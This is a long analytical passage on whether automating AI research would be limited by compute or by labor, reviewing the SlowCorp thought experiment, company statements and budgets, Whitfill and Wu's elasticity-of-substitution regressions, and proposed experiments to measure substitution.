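The alien company grew into a fuller thought experiment. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but very different labor. Each has ten million H100-years, meaning the work that ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in a year. Greenblatt and Lifland set the other numbers as follows, and the last row follows from them:

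| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over its research. Its 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so each can do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Relative to their speed, the company's chips are 50 times slower.

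Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Dropping from NormalCorp's labor to SlowCorp's would then slow progress at least tenfold. The increase in labor from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold too, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp hardly better off has to explain why extra labor stops helping at about the level people happen to have reached.

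One possible explanation is that companies already balance labor and compute. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water would hardly improve it. They doubt this matters much, because compute for AI research has changed by more than seven orders of magnitude without either input becoming useless. But they are counting chips, so their answer is open to Davidson's objection that the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed. One reply in the essay's online discussion was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run a thousand times smaller and do many experiments near that size. It would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research went fast enough.

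Another critic pointed out that SlowCorp is slow partly because AI research methods were developed for a few thousand chips per person, and no one would know how to use 625,000. If researchers had always had that many, they would have automated more of their testing and learned to train large models within a day. SlowCorp would then still be slower than NormalCorp, but it is hard to say by how much. A tenfold slowdown at a badly adapted SlowCorp therefore isn't good evidence that AutomatedCorp, which would have 50 years to adapt, would get a tenfold speedup.

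The thought experiment separates labor from total compute, but it changes the number, speed and quality of the researchers together. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based estimate for a similar case suggests that speed matters much more than number or quality. They guess that making everyone 30 times as fast would speed up progress 7-fold, having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the total because AI researchers would be near-copies with the same blind spots, which gives a speedup of about 26-fold.

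Greenblatt and Lifland also count AutomatedCorp's 50-fold larger staff as only about three times as much labor, because large groups duplicate work and are hard to coordinate. One commenter imagined a thousand research groups finding the same 20 insights 50 times over. The 20-fold speedup therefore does not apply to a company that only adds AI researchers of ordinary speed and skill. Having 50 times as many researchers would give it about three times its present labor, and with the same chips its progress would probably speed up less than threefold.

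## What researchers at AI companies say is scarce

In September 2026, OpenAI described much of AI research as labor-intensive and called compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. By then, the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company had reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI linked the rise to coding agents but noted that its supply of compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear which of the two made the extra experiments possible.

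Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, emphasized compute more that month. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "we're so compute bottlenecked, you've got to focus", and gave this as one reason for dropping Sora, the company's video generator. His remark is evidence that OpenAI is short of chips overall, but weaker evidence that it is short of chips for experiments, since the chips Sora had used could go to other products as easily as to research.

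Several of Brockman's other statements about compute are mainly about serving customers. In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said OpenAI definitely did not have enough compute, and described its business as buying, renting and building compute to "resell it at a margin." In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he suggested that the company with the most compute would win if rival models kept improving at a similar pace, again referring to demand for AI agents. A company can be very short of inference compute even if its researchers have all the experimental compute they can use well.

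In a video that OpenAI posted around the end of 2025, Brockman said demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* described the video as partly a justification for building data centers that the company's revenue could not pay for. Brockman may well be right that chips are scarce. But he would have reason to ask for more of them whether they sped up research a lot or only a little, so his statements are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

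### How companies ration compute

Accounts of who gets the chips are more useful because they describe decisions as well as opinions. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute. This involves ranking about 300 projects in a research organization of 500 people, according to Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (December 2025). That is fewer than two people per project, so OpenAI seems to spread both its researchers and its chips thinly.

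*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a news report from early 2026, also says that researchers have to apply to top executives for resources. One person quoted in it said original, exploratory research had become hard to do and the process was "increasingly political" for people outside the central teams. Chen rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be true, because a researcher outside the central teams may get little compute even if most of it goes to long-term research.

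OpenAI's safety researchers had a similar experience earlier. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to that. OpenAI set compute budgets quarterly, and teams could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The refusals show that executives preferred other uses for the chips, but not how much those uses contributed to progress.

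We would expect a long queue for chips even if labor were the scarcer input. Research teams typically don't pay for their own compute, so they have reason to ask for more as long as more would help at all. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips. Those uses were evidently worthwhile, but they may have been much less valuable than the work they replaced.

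Some shortages come from how a company divides its people and chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the Latent Space podcast that he had once written a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources." If he was right, Google could have given its best project more of both without hiring anyone or buying more chips. Its researchers might have seen this as a lack of compute when the underlying problem was management.

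Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips pushes companies toward risky ideas that could save a great deal of compute. It cites two DeepSeek methods as examples of innovation at such companies: MLA, which reduces the memory a model's attention mechanism needs, and GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. A company with much larger training runs loses more when a risky idea fails, so it may keep to methods it trusts. This is some evidence that labor can substitute for compute. However, Epoch AI notes that companies with more compute can better test whether an algorithm works at larger scales. We also don't know what DeepSeek's researchers would have found with more chips.

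### Judgment, engineering time and data

In March 2024, Patel interviewed Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken, who then worked at Anthropic, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. In the best-known statement in favor of the compute view, Douglas said that compute and research taste, which is a kind of labor, held the Gemini team back more than "sheer engineering work" did. He also said that the best researchers stand out by how fast they get through small experiments, and that working out why an idea failed takes more effort than most people would expect.

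Inference Magazine relies on this interview for most of its analysis of how research might be automated, so its claim that AI companies lack compute and not researchers is not independent of Douglas's testimony. The claim is also stronger than what he said, because a shortage of taste is a shortage of researchers who have it.

Douglas discounted engineering because Google had about 180,000 employees, many of them talented programmers, yet could not simply move thousands of them onto Gemini. He asked why the company couldn't expand its research teams if more engineering were so valuable. One answer is that the new people would have no chips. But Douglas himself called expanding the teams a very complex organizational problem, and people who are hard to organize would add little even with plenty of chips. AI workers might be easier to absorb, since Douglas expected that briefing an AI system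 on a project would at some point become quicker than briefing a new colleague.

Bricken immediately limited the claim to Gemini. He said a lack of talented engineers was a big bottleneck for his own team, which worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The team had many ideas to test and needed people who could quickly build an experiment, read the results and move on to the next. The two men probably disagreed because their work uses compute differently. Interpretability researchers can often study an existing model, whereas a pretraining team has to train new ones.

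Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his team used to be limited by working out the ideal approach, but now the hard part is getting obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organization. Building a safety feature into Gemini means dealing with hundreds of interacting constraints, so one change can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. This is another kind of shortage, of engineering and coordination. It may be less severe for efficiency improvements, which managers have more reason to hurry along.

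Researchers who say compute is scarce can mean different kinds of compute. When Patel interviewed Douglas and Bricken again in May 2025, by which time both worked at Anthropic, one chapter was titled "Inference compute will bottleneck AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. A shortage of inference compute, which is used to run trained models, would limit research labor done by AI as much as it would limit experiments.

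An older set of interviews shows how much the answers depend on a person's daily work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI study, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently left one, and the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Owen asked them to describe a typical day, say which of their tasks AI might automate within five years, and estimate how much time they would save if AI could do two sample tasks. One task was to replace part of a model's design and test the result, and the other was to fix a difficult bug.

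All eight researchers said that engineering and debugging were important and took a lot of time. One had spent at least a month building and testing different versions of a single attention method. Another estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70 percent of coding time. Six stressed planning and choosing what to test, though this seemed to take relatively little of their time. Only three mentioned compute, worrying that AI agents might need so much of it that companies would rather use it for experiments and larger models.

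The eight-to-three split doesn't show that labor is scarcer than compute, because Owen never asked anyone to choose between them, and the three mentioned compute only as an obstacle to automation. Time spent is also a poor measure of scarcity. If a researcher codes for a week and then waits a week for chips, faster coding may only lengthen the wait. The people who ran large experiments described scheduling and monitoring training runs as a substantial job, and one kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. Those who ran small experiments barely mentioned scheduling or monitoring.

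Owen's interviews also predate today's coding agents. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Engineering labor has probably become less scarce since the interviews, which would leave judgment and compute as larger constraints.

Data can also be scarce. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that robotics is severely limited by the difficulty of collecting real-world data, and that work on protein folding and fusion reactors also needs real measurements to confirm progress. Neither more thinking nor more chips would produce those measurements directly. The researcher suggested using abundant AI labor to design laboratories that return results faster. The shortage of data matters less for language models, because AI systems can write some of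 the training data.

### Five times the pace from ten times the compute

When Patel asked Douglas how much more effective he would be with ten times as many chips for his experiments, Douglas guessed that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster". If the pace of progress is proportional to K^e, where K is compute and e is the elasticity, then 10^e = 5, so e is about 0.7. Patel suggested an elasticity of 0.5 during the interview, but that would make the program only about three times as fast.

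That is much higher than the 0.4 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate. By Douglas's figure, researchers with a tenth of their compute would keep 20 percent of their pace, compared with 40 percent by Kokotajlo and Lifland's.

Douglas did not say how much ten times the labor would speed up progress, but it can be estimated by making the usual assumption of constant returns to scale. Here, that means ten times the labor and ten times the compute together would make progress ten times as fast. Since compute alone accounts for a factor of 5, labor must account for the remaining factor of 2. Labor's elasticity is then 0.3, and compute was the scarcer input for Gemini in 2024.

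The assumption could easily be wrong. Ten separate copies of the Gemini program would make many of the same discoveries, and merging them into one program would require more coordination. If ten times as much of both inputs made progress only seven times as fast, labor's factor would fall from 2 to 1.4. But a larger program can specialize more and run tests too large for a smaller one. If progress were instead 15 times as fast, labor's factor would rise to 3.

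If research taste is a separate input, the remaining factor of 2 has to include the gains from both more researchers and researchers with better taste. Hiring ten times as many researchers with ordinary taste would then speed up progress by less than a factor of 2.

The 0.7 figure may be too high for algorithmic progress. Patel asked about chips for experiments, but Douglas answered for the whole Gemini program, which could also use extra compute to train larger models. Larger models would be more capable even without better methods. Douglas offered the number as a rough guess, and he had worked mainly on making models run efficiently and only partly on pretraining.

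Even a precise answer about a tenfold change would tell us little about a thousandfold one. In the table below, the weights in the CES formula are set so that ten times the compute always makes progress five times as fast, as Douglas guessed. Only ρ differs between the rows:

| ρ | Pace with 10× labor | With 1,000× labor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 36 |

Douglas's remark fits all three rows equally well, yet with a thousand times the labor the highest pace is about 12 times the lowest.

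Forethought's five interviewees considered a change of nearly that size, a scenario that amounted to 900 times the labor. A constant elasticity of 0.3 would make progress about 8 times as fast, which falls within their range of guesses. The most cautious guessed that three years of progress would take two, and the most optimistic guessed that sixty would take three. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so even abundant labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Researchers can also have reasons to hope for a particular answer. Another interviewee was glad to hear that people considered compute a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying."

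They also disagreed about whether the gains would last. One expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast, but ten years' worth to come only about three times as fast. Two others expected the speedup to grow over longer periods. Part of the disagreement was about what remains to be discovered. One interviewee thought the easy improvements would run out and later ones would bring less and less unless compute grew too. Another expected a breakthrough comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

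Forethought's scenario assumed more compute than would be available in a software intelligence explosion. The company's compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the AI workers ran on additional chips. The five people would presumably have given lower estimates if a fixed stock of chips had to support both the AI workers and the experiments and training.

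## What company spending shows about trading labor for compute

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate their need for chips to investors, but their budgets show what they chose to pay for. If a company spends its research money well, the split between staff and compute indicates how much a little more of each would add to progress. Changes in that split as chips got cheaper might show how easily one can replace the other.

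### Most research compute pays for exploration

The estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs comes from Epoch AI, which started from press reports of the company's finances. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which would mean that the research compute used in 2024 cost $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion.

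The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. These ranges imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. The central estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly a year was $500 million. If the true cost was three times as high, 70 percent of the money would still have gone to other things.

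Besides experiments, the compute spending outside final training runs covered synthetic training data, basic research and models that companies never release, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They also examined two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI, which spent more than 20 times as much as either. Without MiniMax's video models, whose cost is especially uncertain, its share would be about 12 percent. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments' share of the computation performed is probably lower than their share of spending.

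A company behind the frontier can learn from its rivals which ideas work. If that knowledge saved many experiments, such companies should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than frontier companies do. MiniMax may fit this pattern, but Z.ai spends about the same share of its compute on exploration as OpenAI. This is slight evidence against the idea that better judgment could replace most experiments. However, the comparison covers only three companies and has large margins of error, and Z.ai may have been exploring questions its rivals had not answered.

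The most direct figures come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and how it trains them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the institute's Olmo 3 models took 8.34 million chip-hours. Development used 82.2 percent of that, which includes failed runs, comparisons of data mixtures and searches for good settings. The share was about 50 percent for the institute's earlier models. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to additional training stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

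Dividing development compute by the compute of the final runs gives the number of full-size trials the institute could have run at each stage. In pretraining, where development took 68.5 percent of the compute, that number is about two. It is between 10 and 13 in reinforcement learning and about 33 in preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A shortage of near-frontier experiments is therefore much more plausible in pretraining than in the later stages, at least for a developer of this size. The later stages also account for more of the work than they used to, which may have eased the shortage overall.

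### What a budget share measures

None of these figures include staff. MiniMax reported spending 4.6 times its revenue on cloud computing for training in 2024. The Chinese website Taibo gives the company's revenue that year as $30.5 million and its research and development spending as $189 million, so compute made up about 74 percent of that spending. Without final training runs, compute's share would be roughly 69 percent. At Z.ai, compute rose from 17 percent of research and development spending in 2022 to 72 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post about the company's prospectus.

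Economists can turn spending shares into elasticities if an extra dollar is equally useful to the company whether it goes to chips or salaries. Suppose the company spends $60 million a year on experimental compute and $40 million on researchers. One percent more compute costs $600,000 and 1 percent more labor costs $400,000, so the extra compute must bring 1.5 times as much progress as the extra labor.

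Let K be the amount of compute, L the amount of labor, p the price of compute, w the wage, and MP the extra progress from one more unit of an input. The budget is balanced when MP_K/p = MP_L/w. An input's elasticity is its MP times its quantity, divided by total output, so at that point the ratio of compute's elasticity to labor's is pK/wL, the ratio of spending on the two inputs. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add up to 1, and each equals its input's share of spending. In the example they are 0.6 and 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. They add that even if managers choose badly, the shares still reflect what the managers believe about the value of each input.

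OpenAI's figures for 2024 show how much the answer depends on what counts as research spending. Press reports put the company's salaries at about $700 million. Staff at AI companies also receive much of their pay as shares, and Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is only 40 percent of the total, which would raise the bill to $1.75 billion. Experimental compute could be the $1 billion in the accounts, the $2 billion that OpenAI may actually have used, or the $4.5 billion left after subtracting final runs from all research and development compute. These choices give the following shares for compute:

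| Experimental compute | Salaries only ($0.7 billion) | Total pay ($1.75 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 59% | 36% |
| $2 billion | 74% | 53% |
| $4.5 billion | 87% | 72% |

The elasticity of compute could therefore be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, a range that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.4 and Douglas's 0.7. The bottom right figure uses the broadest measure of each input and is probably the best of the six. Leaving out staff who don't do research would raise it, and leaving out compute for synthetic data would lower it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which implies a similar figure for compute. On this evidence, compute is the scarcer input today, though not overwhelmingly.

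The reasoning fails if companies cannot buy what they want at a steady price. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it 1.18 times as fast. By those guesses, labor's elasticity is about 2.5 times that of compute, yet the commenter put Anthropic's spending on researchers at about 0.28 times its spending on research compute. The two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of about nine. The guesses may be wrong, but Whitfill and Wu agreed that a company might hold back from hiring because rapid growth is disruptive, or buy extra chips because large orders come with discounts. If a company is holding back from hiring, labor is worth more to it than labor's share of the budget indicates.

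Very high pay for a few people does not much change the shares of spending that go to labor and compute. If OpenAI paid 20 researchers $50 million a year each, they would cost $1 billion. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. If half of that went to research, the 20 researchers would cost 4 percent as much as the research compute. Such salaries would show that one more exceptional researcher is worth a lot. But elasticity measures the effect of enlarging the whole workforce by 1 percent, which can be small even when a few people are extremely valuable. Part of the pay may also reflect the value of keeping a researcher away from a competitor.

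Budget shares describe only small changes, so researchers can't use them alone to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. They also need to see how companies respond when the relative price of the two changes.

Z.ai's spending history could mean that labor and compute are substitutes or that they are complements. As chips became cheaper per unit of computation, Z.ai spent a growing share of its budget on them. A company does this when the two inputs are substitutes, because it shifts toward the one that has become cheaper. But Z.ai was also building larger models. If useful tests have to grow with the models, each test was becoming more expensive, and Z.ai paid for the tests instead of using more researchers to avoid them. That would make labor and compute complements.

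### Whitfill and Wu's regression

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. In their model, a company chooses the cheapest mix of human researchers and experimental compute for the amount of research it wants. They assumed that AI systems did no research during this period, an assumption they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

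With the CES formula, the cheapest mix follows a simple rule:

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

Here K_res is experimental compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The logarithms turn percentage changes into differences, so σ is the slope of the line that best fits the data, which a regression finds. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant so that a company that always used a lot of compute per employee would not distort the slope. As a result, nearly all the information about σ comes from changes within companies over time.

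The slope was 2.58, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.34. The standard error rose to 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu allowed for their doubts about the data. A σ of 2.58 would make researchers and compute easy substitutes. A thousand times the labor would then speed up progress more than 300-fold with no new chips, under the CES formula with equal weights.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to K_res/K_tra, where K_tra is training compute. The rule becomes:

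ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln(K_tra)

Adding one variable, training compute, lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, so the estimate most naturally suggests that σ is close to zero, which would make extra researchers nearly useless without extra experiments.

### Why one added variable reverses the answer

The same history can support both conclusions. In a hypothetical example, wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. A company keeps the same number of employees, while its experimental compute and its largest training run both grow 400-fold.

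When relative prices changed tenfold, the company increased its raw compute per employee 400-fold. Since 10 to the power 2.6 is about 400, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2.6 by this measure, which suggests that the company readily replaced labor with compute.

When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, the company has not substituted it for labor. Each experiment now needs 400 times as much compute, at a tenth of the price relative to salaries, so an experiment costs 40 times as much relative to a salary. The company still runs the same number of experiments per employee. Because it did not respond to the higher price by using more people and fewer experiments, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments (σ) is zero.

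The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment must be to be informative, and company accounts can't show which assumption is right. Raw compute is the right measure if an experiment that was informative in 2016 would be just as informative today, but near-frontier experiments are the right measure if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs. The necessary size could also be growing more slowly than training runs, which would put the right measure somewhere between the two.

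The relative price of compute also moved in opposite directions in the two versions. In the raw version, chips became cheaper relative to people, so the result shows how readily companies used compute in place of labor. In the near-frontier version, experiments became more expensive relative to people, as they would under automation. The CES formula assumes that substitution is equally easy in both directions, but buying more chips to avoid hiring may be much easier than thinking harder to avoid running experiments. The near-frontier result is therefore more relevant to the dispute, if its data are sound.

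### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

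The near-frontier estimates are always below 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. The raw estimates are less stable. From 2020 onward, the raw estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the data hardly distinguish it from 1.

The last row came from an online discussion of an early version of the study. A commenter pointed out that the study left out how better algorithms make experiments cheaper, and so understated how much the price of compute had fallen. Others thought the efficiency of experiments might improve more slowly than that of AI researchers, but the authors accepted the basic point. They assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months, adjusted the price of compute accordingly and ran the regression again. Companies now seemed to have responded to a much larger price change, so the estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

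The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it would make labor and compute mild complements rather than strong substitutes. The estimate also falls within Davidson's preferred range, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.83 to 1. It is still too imprecise to settle much, since two standard errors either side give a range from 0.69 to 1.10. With equal weights in the CES formula, a σ of 0.69 would limit progress to less than five times today's pace, while a σ of 1.10 would imply no limit.

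The adjustment makes no difference to the near-frontier version, where greater efficiency makes both the experiments and the largest run more capable. The authors agreed with commenters that a company could avoid this by freezing the size of its largest run and letting experiments use less compute. None of the four companies did that for long, so the data cannot show how well it would work.

The data on experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI points out that it is unclear what OpenAI's accounts include under each heading. Wu's later work with Denain suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs, so the true ratio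 may be nearly 30 times higher than the one assumed.

An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimate of σ, because the regression uses only changes. The authors made this point when another commenter noted that the study's compute figures implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, which had reported spending at least $1 billion. They showed that the estimate stays the same as long as the error is unrelated to relative prices, though they agreed that the gap should make people more cautious. However, the ratio of development compute to final training compute has probably changed over time. At the Allen Institute, it rose from about one hour of development per hour of final training to 4.6 hours. If the four companies made a similar shift as chips got cheaper, their compute per employee grew faster than the study assumes, and the true σ for raw compute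 is higher than estimated.

The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, so the data include no cases of a company running more or fewer of them. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, once as the added variable and once, divided by three, as experimental compute, so the part they share cancels out. The estimate then reflects how the number of employees moved with relative prices in years with similar training compute, which is little evidence about experiments. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in compute per employee, but much of that fit comes from using training compute to predict itself. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed, so it should count for little as evidence that labor and near-frontier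 experiments are complements.

The labor data have problems too. The employee counts include sales and product staff, which biases the result if companies hired more of them as their businesses grew. Reliable wage data come only from the financial statements of DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. For other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu estimated the pay of a mid-level research scientist from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They also treated all researchers as equal, and acknowledged that their estimates therefore leave out any gain from faster or more capable researchers. The older estimates that Davidson criticized have the same limitation.

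Even with perfect data, the estimate might be wrong, because wages and compute can rise together for other reasons. If researchers learn to make better use of large clusters, for example, companies will buy more compute per researcher and also pay researchers more, and the regression will wrongly count this as a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid the problem by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the wages a company pays but should not otherwise affect how it does research. The results barely changed. But local wages rose over the same years in which chips got cheaper and training runs grew, so the instrument may mostly reflect the passage of time. The 27 observations also come from only four companies that followed similar trends, so they provide far less information than 27 independent observations would.

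When Whitfill and Wu first posted the results, they leaned toward the near-frontier version and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if the raw version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. They acknowledged that this test is not conclusive, because adding a variable to a wrong model can make it worse. In the published paper, they did not choose between the versions. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

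Later budgets may be even harder to interpret, because coding agents supply labor but their cost appears in the accounts as compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A rising compute share of spending could therefore mean that the company is buying more labor. No company has published what it spends on inference compute for research, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute spending buys labor.

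### Experiments that could measure substitution

The most convincing study would assign staff and compute at random. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies do this with their own research teams. In a simple version, some teams would get twice the staff, some twice the compute, some both and some neither. If labor and compute are complements, extra staff should help a team more if it also gets extra compute.

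The difference would be hard to see with changes this small. With equal weights on labor and compute and constant returns to scale, if σ is 0.5, doubling the staff speeds up a team by 33 percent with its usual compute and by 50 percent with doubled compute. If σ is 0.83, the figures are 40 and 43 percent. Research results vary so much from team to team that a company might need hundreds of teams to detect the gap between 40 and 43 percent. Teams also learn from one another, so a team with little compute could look productive because it borrowed results from a team with more.

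Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper design that uses AI labor in place of human labor. With this design, a company can give one team 100 times as many agents as another, which it could never do with people. With that much extra labor, the CES formula gives such different results for a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 1 that even a rough measure of progress could be enough to distinguish them. The design would also test the shift from scarce to abundant labor, which is the change that matters for automation.

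However, agents cannot yet fully replace researchers. A team with 100 times as many agents might stall because its researchers could not review all the work, which would look like a shortage of compute. Giving some of the agent-rich teams more chips would help distinguish these causes. If the extra chips made no difference, human attention would be the more likely limit. The company would also have to count the chips that run the agents, since it could have used them for experiments.

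Others have proposed giving individual researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Outside the large AI companies, such a study could show whether people with few chips still find improvements to small models, but not whether those improvements work in the largest models, because checking that takes a frontier-size training run. The experiments with teams have the same limitation. Even a company that measured σ perfectly for small models would not know whether its tests must get larger as its training runs do. Whitfill and Wu's two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about this.

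The cheapest proposal, from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Comparing the first two answers would show which input is scarcer today, and the third would replace the assumption of constant returns to scale with an estimate. The survey would reveal much less about σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, 41 percent if it is 1 and 46 percent if it is 2, and few managers could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Questions about a hundredfold increase would separate the cases better, but no manager has seen staff grow that much while compute stayed fixed.

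## Where past gains in training efficiency came from

Past algorithmic progress is a different kind of evidence from company budgets. If it came from a steady flow of new ideas, more researchers should produce more of it. If it came mostly from a few ideas that were useful because training runs kept growing, the same researchers would have achieved much less with a fixed amount of training compute.

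### The 22,000-fold estimate

The estimate that later studies have tried to explain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The group collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The group then fitted a formula of this form:

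L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The other values come from the fit. If a and b were zero, this would be an ordinary scaling law. Positive values mean that a model needs fewer parameters and less text each year to reach the same loss. Since training compute is about 6·N·D, the two reductions multiply.

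By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation because no gain in their data reached 10,000-fold. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is also wide, at 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a gain of between about 190-fold and 17 million-fold over nine years.

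The method treats progress as the part of the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, without identifying any innovations. Economists similarly measure technological progress by the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual model as C = A·T, where C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers measure C and T, then calculate A as C/T, so A includes anything that makes compute more productive, such as better training data. The model also assumes that an innovation multiplies compute by the same factor in small and large runs, which Ho and colleagues warned might be wrong.

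Another assumption is that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the study, called this clearly false in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He added that, according to Parker Whitfill, correcting for it could reduce the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

### Testing innovations one at a time

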